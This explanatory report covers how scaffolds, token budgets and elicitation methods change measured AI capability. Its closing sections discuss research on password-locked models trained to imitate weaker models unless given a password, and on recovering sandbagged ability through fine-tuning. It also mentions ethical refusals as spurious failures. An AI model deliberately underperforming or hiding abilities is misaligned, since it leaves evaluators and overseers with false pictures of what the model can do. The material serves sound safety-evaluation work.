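METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between its own scaffolds and coding products like Claude Code, which have had far more engineering. To check whether its scaffolds made its measurements too low, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. It then resampled the data many times and compared the two time horizons in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse.

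METR also checked whether the comparison might have been unfair to the commercial products. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Because Claude Code might have needed more than its limit of 8 million tokens, METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The most likely explanation is that people normally use these products interactively. With Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes finished its four-step plan, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its versions of both products were rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a model tuned for Codex, might have done better than GPT-5. METR's error bars are also too wide to rule out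 a moderate difference.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found similar scores but very different token use across scaffolds. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the scaffolds' scores were 0 to 8 points apart. The largest gap had a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the others included zero. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million with OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

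Longer runs don't explain this difference, because OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many steps. Vats and Golev think the main causes are a fast-growing record that gets sent again at every step and differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Because of the counting differences, the true ratio may be smaller than 40. Although their scores are close, the scaffolds also failed in different ways that a user would notice. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of steps, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

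In both studies, a gap of a few points could come from the scaffold or from chance. Liu and Han checked for chance by rerunning the same model and scaffold with nothing changed. They tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source programs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

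No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, with four of the models, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. They also show that a single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, which was statistically significant, but no difference was significant over both runs together.

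A study of science tasks had a similar result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, from molecular simulation to identifying chemicals. In its statistical model, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But these shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The three models differed widely in ability, while both scaffolds were simple tool-calling loops. The scaffold's share could have been much larger if one of the scaffolds had discarded the model's reasoning.

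### Larger differences in other tests

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, began as an attempt to compare models under standard conditions. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would therefore have favoured one developer. Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, scoring higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce results from published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

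In December 2025, HAL's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench Hard, CORE-Agent, proved a poor choice for the newest models. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
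| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. That is 16 more tasks solved, far more than a rerun would normally change on a test of this size. The score later rose to 95% only because the team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task. Opus 4.1's drop is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The higher score for Opus 4.5 also cost less. *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's table of results, lists $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent.

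HAL's team wasn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, a scaffold that was fair when the testers built it can later become unfair without anyone changing it.

The other large effect comes from GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models: ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a complete plan before acting. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his hypotheses before collecting data and ran each of 139 questions up to three times per model and scaffold.

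On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a 28-point difference. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap.

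The 28 points are not a clean measure of the scaffold's design, for three reasons:

- ReAct had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Opus did much better with both of those scaffolds, so the tools may explain part of the gap.
- A software fault made many of the Claude runs fail. The 28-point figure leaves these runs out, and the gap is 14 points if they count as wrong answers. As with refusals, leaving them out can distort the score, and this fault came from a tool for fetching web pages, so it may have struck some kinds of question more than others.
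- Starace turned off the models' reasoning to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may be worth more to a model that can't reason privately first.

The study is therefore good evidence that a tester could report very different GAIA scores for the same model, but weaker evidence that a team of planner, actor and rater is better than a simple loop.

### Models trained on one scaffold

A model may do badly with a scaffold because its developers trained it on a different one. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this on four open models that other groups had fine-tuned for coding, and on their base models. One of the fine-tuned models, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, was trained on recorded runs of the OpenHands scaffold. It solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, 44.2% with Claude Code, 37.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 8.4% with OpenCode. A model from Nebius, also trained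 on OpenHands, solved 49.7% with OpenHands and 20.4% with mini-SWE-agent.

The model scored 8.4% because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so in most runs the scaffold found no action to carry out. We can infer almost nothing about the model's programming ability from this score.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates most of this dependence, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points, but this is less clear from their results. The base model Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% with OpenHands to 8.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a proportionally larger drop than the Nebius model's. Every fine-tuned model also scored higher than its base model on every scaffold, except SWE-Lego with OpenCode, so training on one scaffold usually improved performance on the others too, though by less.

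Models used through commercial APIs show less sign of this, at least for coding. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks with DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 with the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher with Claude Code than with the other scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, and no higher on the hard ones. Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench may be a counterexample, depending on which of the HAL team's explanations is right.

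### What separates large effects from small ones

Most large score changes with a known cause occurred because the scaffold deprived the model of something the task required. The model was missing its own reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 and a working way to act in SWE-Lego's case.

Liu and Han traced another large effect to a limit on the length of each reply. On the 445-task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. When the limit cut off a reply, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Cut-off replies ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, 33 of which failed. On the tasks where this had happened, raising the limit increased the number of successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

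A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can affect the score even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds by Zheng and colleagues, in which one scaffold, run with the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the large spreads in published comparisons may therefore reflect how carefully the testers connected each scaffold to the benchmark.

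Coding scaffolds give similar scores because most of them supply everything the model needs. A command line is enough to read files, edit them and run tests, so extra tools mainly offer other ways to do the same things. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another, and both times Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of its normal range. The program under repair also records the model's earlier changes, which the model can check by opening the files. A puzzle game has no such record of the model's guesses about the rules, which may be why discarding the model's reasoning did much more harm there.

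This doesn't explain every case. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, with two runs per scaffold, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. They did not identify a cause. An effect measured with one model or set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the effect with another.

Testers can find many of these faults by checking how the failed runs ended. Cut-off replies, unreadable tool requests and missing history suggest that the score is too low, and testers can fix these faults and run the tasks again. Trying a second scaffold also helps, but similar scores from two scaffolds don't prove that either shows the model's full ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra could have had mediocre scores on ARC-AGI-3 with two different scaffolds if both discarded its reasoning.

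## How much does the compute budget change the score?

Even with a good scaffold, a model can score lower if the run stops too soon, and how much lower depends on the task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on a set of hacking tasks lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, but a limit 600 times the usual one made almost no difference on a set of medical questions.

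### One long attempt or several

Testers can use extra tokens in two ways. Serial compute goes into one long run, in which the model can explore, test its work and fix mistakes. Parallel compute goes into several runs that each start from scratch. A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million.

Testers usually report parallel runs as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

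pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, solves a task 20% of the time. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so pass@5 is about 67%.

In practice the tester doesn't know p. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. If Larch gets a typical two successes in ten runs, the formula gives 67%. An unlucky set with one success gives 41%, and a lucky set with three gives 83%, so bad luck lowers the estimate by 26 points while good luck raises it by only 16. The paper's estimator removes this bias. The tester runs the task n times, counts c successes, and computes

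pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimate from one set of runs can be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero over many sets.

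The tester has to calculate pass@5 for each task and then average over the tasks. If Larch always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its overall success rate is 20% and its pass@5 is also 20%, not the 67% it would be if every independent attempt at every task had a 20% chance of success. Real results can be close to this case, as Nguyen and Fithian found with METR's repeated runs.

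Pass@k measures a usable ability when the user can tell which attempt succeeded. For example, an attacker knows whether a break-in worked, and a programmer can run the tests. METR's (2026) review of capability metrics cites AlphaCode, a programming model that solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. The review also cites evidence that, without an automatic check, common ways of choosing among attempts, such as a majority vote, stop improving after several hundred attempts. A patient who receives ten different diagnoses gains little from one being right if they can't tell which, so pass@10 would overstate the model's usefulness to that patient.

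### The AI Security Institute's study

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured the effect of the compute budget by letting models run far beyond the usual limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also used earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

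All six models used the same simple ReAct scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the model received the score for each answer. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer. Each model ran five times on each task under each condition, and a run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first got the answer right. A run that took 6 million tokens counts as a success only at budgets of at least 6 million. The researchers can therefore use one set of long runs to calculate the score at every smaller budget. AISI calls the line of score against budget a capability curve.

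AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two coding benchmarks. On mathematics and academic questions the improvement was about 22%, though the academic questions had a limit of 5 million. The technical paper starts instead from the budgets that published evaluations usually allow, and some of its gains are much smaller:

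| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

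Testers who stop coding runs at 1 million tokens will therefore report scores that are clearly too low, while those who use the highest of the usual limits will report scores that are only slightly too low. This is consistent with METR's check of Claude Code, in which a larger budget barely changed the result. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain is equivalent to solving between one and two more of them.

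The cybersecurity tests needed the largest budgets. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks, and up to 50 million for some of them. An earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

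Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. The 80% horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours for the best models on the hacking tasks. For models released over the past year, the trend in these horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months.

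Both time horizons are rough estimates. AISI estimated the lower one by counting only the successes that came early in a run, but a model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked differently. METR recommends telling models their budget for this reason, though it says the size of the effect is unclear. The higher estimate is rough because success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate, according to another AISI post that METR quotes. The increase from 2 to 14 hours is good evidence that the small budget hid a lot of ability, but the exact ratio of seven is less reliable.

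On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI explains that compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and the models had no tools for the medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the knowledge, the scaffold may not have suited the task, or the AI grader may have failed to reward better answers. The flat curve therefore may not hold for other setups, and a model that could search medical literature might benefit from a larger budget.

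### When separate attempts help, and when they don't

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it. At AISI's limits, the ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench.

The HealthBench gain is the largest and probably the least useful, since a patient can't tell which of ten answers is the best. Some of it may also come from grading errors. The AI grader's scores often differed widely from those of two stronger models, and when only the best of ten attempts has to pass, errors in the model's favour affect the result more than errors against it. This weakens McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel out because the scores were too high about as often as too low.

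On the mathematics and coding benchmarks, the ten short runs were better only when the total budget was close to AISI's limit. With a smaller budget, each short run ended before the model had got far enough. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain why in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. The number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range. If Larch nearly always needs 8 to 12 million tokens for a task, ten runs of 1 million will almost certainly all fail. Even a high pass@k score from short runs can therefore miss tasks that the model would solve in a long run.

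Continuing a very long run eventually improves the result less than spending the same compute on new attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four AI agents on four benchmarks at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best solution from ten times as many attempts has 10-to-1 odds of beating the best from the smaller set. All four agents were still improving at the largest budgets, but by less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

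Extra tokens can also make results worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 competition mathematics problems. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested an agent on estimating redshifts in astronomy. When the agent had no extra information about the task, a longer budget lowered its average score from −0.43 to −0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It had apparently gone further with a wrong approach. When the agent knew more about the task's interface, a longer budget raised the score.

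AISI's curves can't show losses like these, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The published curves are therefore appropriate for an attacker who tests every attempt, but they overstate success for a user who reads only the final answer.

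### Why a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The relationship roughly follows a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)^b

The fitted exponent b is about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

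Suppose Larch needs 1 million tokens for a one-hour task and b is 1. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it will fail every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is, but the limit won't affect shorter tasks. A tester who fits a time horizon to these results will get a low value and may conclude that Larch can't handle long work. With a limit of 50 million, the cut-off moves to 50 hours.

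In AISI's data, this twentyfold increase in tokens lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the horizon would have lengthened at least twentyfold, so the smaller gain suggests that many of the failures at 50 million tokens came from lack of ability.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relationship for mathematics problems. It compared the number of tokens models used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. The relationship was often a power law, usually with an exponent below 1, but the comparison included only problems that the models already solved fairly reliably. Low reliability limited the models more than the number of tokens they needed, and their success rates fell to 50% on problems that took people a few hours.

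The power law is a poor basis for predicting how many tokens much longer tasks need. AISI also says that a one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions, which doesn't fit its own exponent. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so with an exponent of at most 1 it would need at most 40 times the tokens, but AISI's figures rise about a thousandfold. The longest METR tasks also take humans only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with human time in the same way beyond that.

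### How to tell that a run stopped too early

If a capability curve is still rising at the token limit, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise by comparing the score y at the limit L with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(L) − y(L/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The gain, g, is the number of points a model's score rises per tenfold increase in tokens, and a g below 1 counts as a plateau. If the model Larch scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the tester should raise the limit. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in the hacking test were still improving at 50 million.

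The rule counts a difference as small as 0.3 points as a rise. On 100 tasks with ten runs each, that is three runs out of 1,000, so borderline cases could easily be chance.

A flat curve can also mislead, because something other than the token limit may have ended the runs. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback used up their tokens. On the other four benchmarks, 92–100% of such runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens alone would have changed little on those four, but a scaffold that prompted the model to try a new idea might have raised the score.

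AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget", based on the point at which more compute stops helping a model solve harder tasks. A tester who stops below this budget can't tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. The figure will differ between benchmarks, and testers will have to update it for new models. AISI and Irregular found that many earlier models levelled off quickly, while those released from November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research institute MIRI, found a plateau for every release period it examined. The minimum therefore probably exists, but testers may have to pay for runs beyond it to find it.

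Shorter runs can be enough to answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Their full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often what a safety evaluator most needs to know.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the low point. That budget makes sense for a company that wants cheap results, but a safety evaluator who stops there will miss successes that need a larger budget.

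Readers often can't apply any of these checks to published scores. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Who would spend this much?

A score from a very large budget is a poor measure of ordinary use. Most customers don't have a model work through 50 million tokens, and they don't have a grader that signals when its answer is right.

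The cost of a large token budget is a weak objection when the question is what an attacker could do. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which even a small criminal group could afford. Evaluators bear most of the expense because they have to run many tasks several times. At that average, five runs on each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by comparison, spent less than $2 per run.

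Falling prices weaken the objection further. METR quotes research showing that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance continues to require more spending. An ordinary user may therefore later be able to afford to reach a score that only a well-funded team can reach this year.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to whether a run is extravagant. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bigger tasks take people more work too. If a model's token use grows in proportion to human time, its cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost. AISI's runs on The Last Ones had a cost limit of about $80, for an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. That is about $4 per expert hour, so someone who wanted the work done would have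 little reason to stop at a smaller budget.

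## How do evaluators draw out a model's full ability?

A larger token budget does little to help a model that has misread the task, lacks a tool or refuses to start. Evaluators can address these problems by changing the instructions, fixing the scaffold or training the model further. In experiments where researchers had deliberately hidden an ability, training on a few good examples often recovered most of it. Outside testers may not be able to train the model through a public API, and even those who can may miss abilities that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

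### Methods, from least access to most

Anyone with an API account can rewrite the instructions and add worked examples. This takes little more than staff time and a longer prompt, and it can recover marks that a model loses by misunderstanding the question or using the wrong format. But a prompt can give too much help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses the example of translating single words from French into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to bring out its ability, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the ability itself.

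Giving a model tools requires the same account plus an isolated computer where the model's commands can run safely. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access. The interpreter helps when a model uses the right method but makes mistakes in long calculations. Setup mainly takes engineering time, and a model with internet access could look up the answers if they are online.

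Making several attempts and choosing the best also needs no special access. As with pass@k, it helps only if the tester can tell which attempt succeeded. Without an automatic check, the tester can have several copies of the model criticise each other's answers, though they may all make the same mistake.

To repair a scaffold, the tester needs complete records of the failed runs and someone to read them. The gains can be large when something in the setup is blocking the model, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The work mainly takes skilled staff time.

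Fine-tuning requires the weights or a training service from the developer. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects demonstrations of good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. Either method can remove a refusal or a bad habit that no known prompt removes. Demonstrations are expensive if experts have to write them, and reinforcement learning requires a reliable grader and a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools, so it can't replace the other methods.

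AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The gain on any particular task could fall outside that range, but the research shows that a test with a single plain prompt can greatly underestimate a model's ability.

### A procedure for elicitation

Without agreed rules, evaluators could keep adjusting the setup until the score looked right. METR (2024) published example guidelines to prevent this. Under these guidelines, evaluators split the tasks into a development set and a test set. They read failed runs on the development set to improve the setup, then report the score from the test set. If they used the same tasks for both, they might fit the setup to quirks of those tasks and get a score the model couldn't repeat on others.

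The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, but if the tester tells it to check less, it may make mistakes on another.

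If a failure is spurious and caused by the model's habits, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it. The mistake should also recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions may just be poor at judging difficulty.

Evaluators can stop working on the development set once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with every other major type of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set and read its failures too. They correct any spurious ones by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success, but they still count real failures as failures.

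These rules push the score upwards because only failed runs can be rerun. This is appropriate for a safety evaluation, where underestimating a model is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, but it would overstate the model's ability in a product comparison. If a score falls significantly after exclusions and reruns, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

A failure counts as "real" if evaluators can't currently fix it, which doesn't prove a limit of the model. METR's 2024 examples of real failures include difficulty compressing everything a model has learned on a long task into its context window. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3, which compaction and retained reasoning largely solved. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

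AISI's protocol treats elicitation as a scientific experiment. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and check that no test data leaks into the development work. They also report methods that failed, so colleagues don't repeat them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, gives more specific advice on dividing the tasks in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests using two to five tasks for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a tester with very many tasks could tune on a smaller share. Evaluators should record every change, including those they later abandon, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

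### An example with numbers

Suppose a tester has 200 programming tasks for Larch, the invented model. The tester uses 4 for exploration, 146 for development and 50 for the final test. With a plain scaffold, Larch solves 73 of the development tasks, or 50%. The tester reads the 73 failed runs and sorts them:

| Cause of failure | Tasks | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold cut off long instructions | 22 | Spurious | Repair the bug |
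| Larch waited for a user to approve its plan | 12 | Spurious | State that nobody will reply |
| Larch ran out of tokens while checking each step | 9 | Trade-off | Display the remaining budget |
| Larch misunderstood the program | 30 | Real | Ask for a written plan first |

The first three changes raise the development score to 99 tasks, or 68%. Some of the repaired runs still fail because Larch can now read the full instructions but can't do the work. Asking for a written plan adds three more tasks, bringing the score to 70%. Several other prompts make no difference. The tester has fixed the spurious failures and tried to improve everything else, so they stop development.

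On the 50 test tasks, Larch solves 25 with the plain scaffold and 33 with the improved one. The tester reads the 17 failures and finds that a download server was offline during two of the runs. Larch repeats both tasks and solves one. The final score is 34 out of 50, or 68%, compared with 50% for the plain scaffold.

The test score is close to the development score of 70%, so there is little sign that the tester fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. But with 50 test tasks, the standard error is about 6.6 points and the 95% range is roughly 55–81%. A larger test set would narrow that range but leave fewer tasks for finding faults.

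In the first section's example, Larch's best obtainable score was 80%, so the procedure has reduced the elicitation gap from 30 points to about 12, but the tester cannot know that 12 points remain. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong. Nicholas Carlini's result on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code is an example of what such a second attempt can find.

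### Tests with an ability that researchers had hidden

Evaluators rarely know a model's full ability, so they can't easily tell whether elicitation has worked. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by building "password-locked" models. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and used the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

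The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this recovery took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

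The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their scores with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers argue that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If the newer model had hidden abilities that the earlier one lacked, this training might not have revealed them.

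Training on one kind of locked problem usually unlocked other kinds. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the rest, and training on either mathematics or programming had a similar effect on the other, even when the two had different passwords. But training on tasks that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones. Extra practice on harmless tasks may therefore fail to reveal an ability if the model already performs normally on them.

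Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations. In one method, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes in code. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak mathematician and rarely found a correct solution to reinforce.

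The training method also affects how many demonstrations the model needs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with a method that changes far fewer. The narrower method recovered more of the suppressed ability in nearly all comparisons, and its results varied less between trials. On a 24-billion-parameter model, it did better with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. If fine-tuning fails to draw out an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because another method might have worked on the same data.

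### How closely do these models resemble real ones?

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than many real models with hidden abilities. They were trained to follow a simple rule, performing well only when the prompt contains the password, while a real model might underperform for several reasons that vary with the situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong behaviour directly into their models, which may have made it easier to bring back.

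They tested part of this concern with very small models that learned to compose simple mathematical functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later, but the number was still small. This makes it less likely that the main results depend on adding the lock late in training. A large model with a more complicated reason for underperforming might still be harder to unlock.

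The study also provides little evidence about what testers can achieve with prompts alone. Greenblatt and colleagues considered their models a poor test of prompt-based methods because they had made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompting. They did not try to imitate a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, either.

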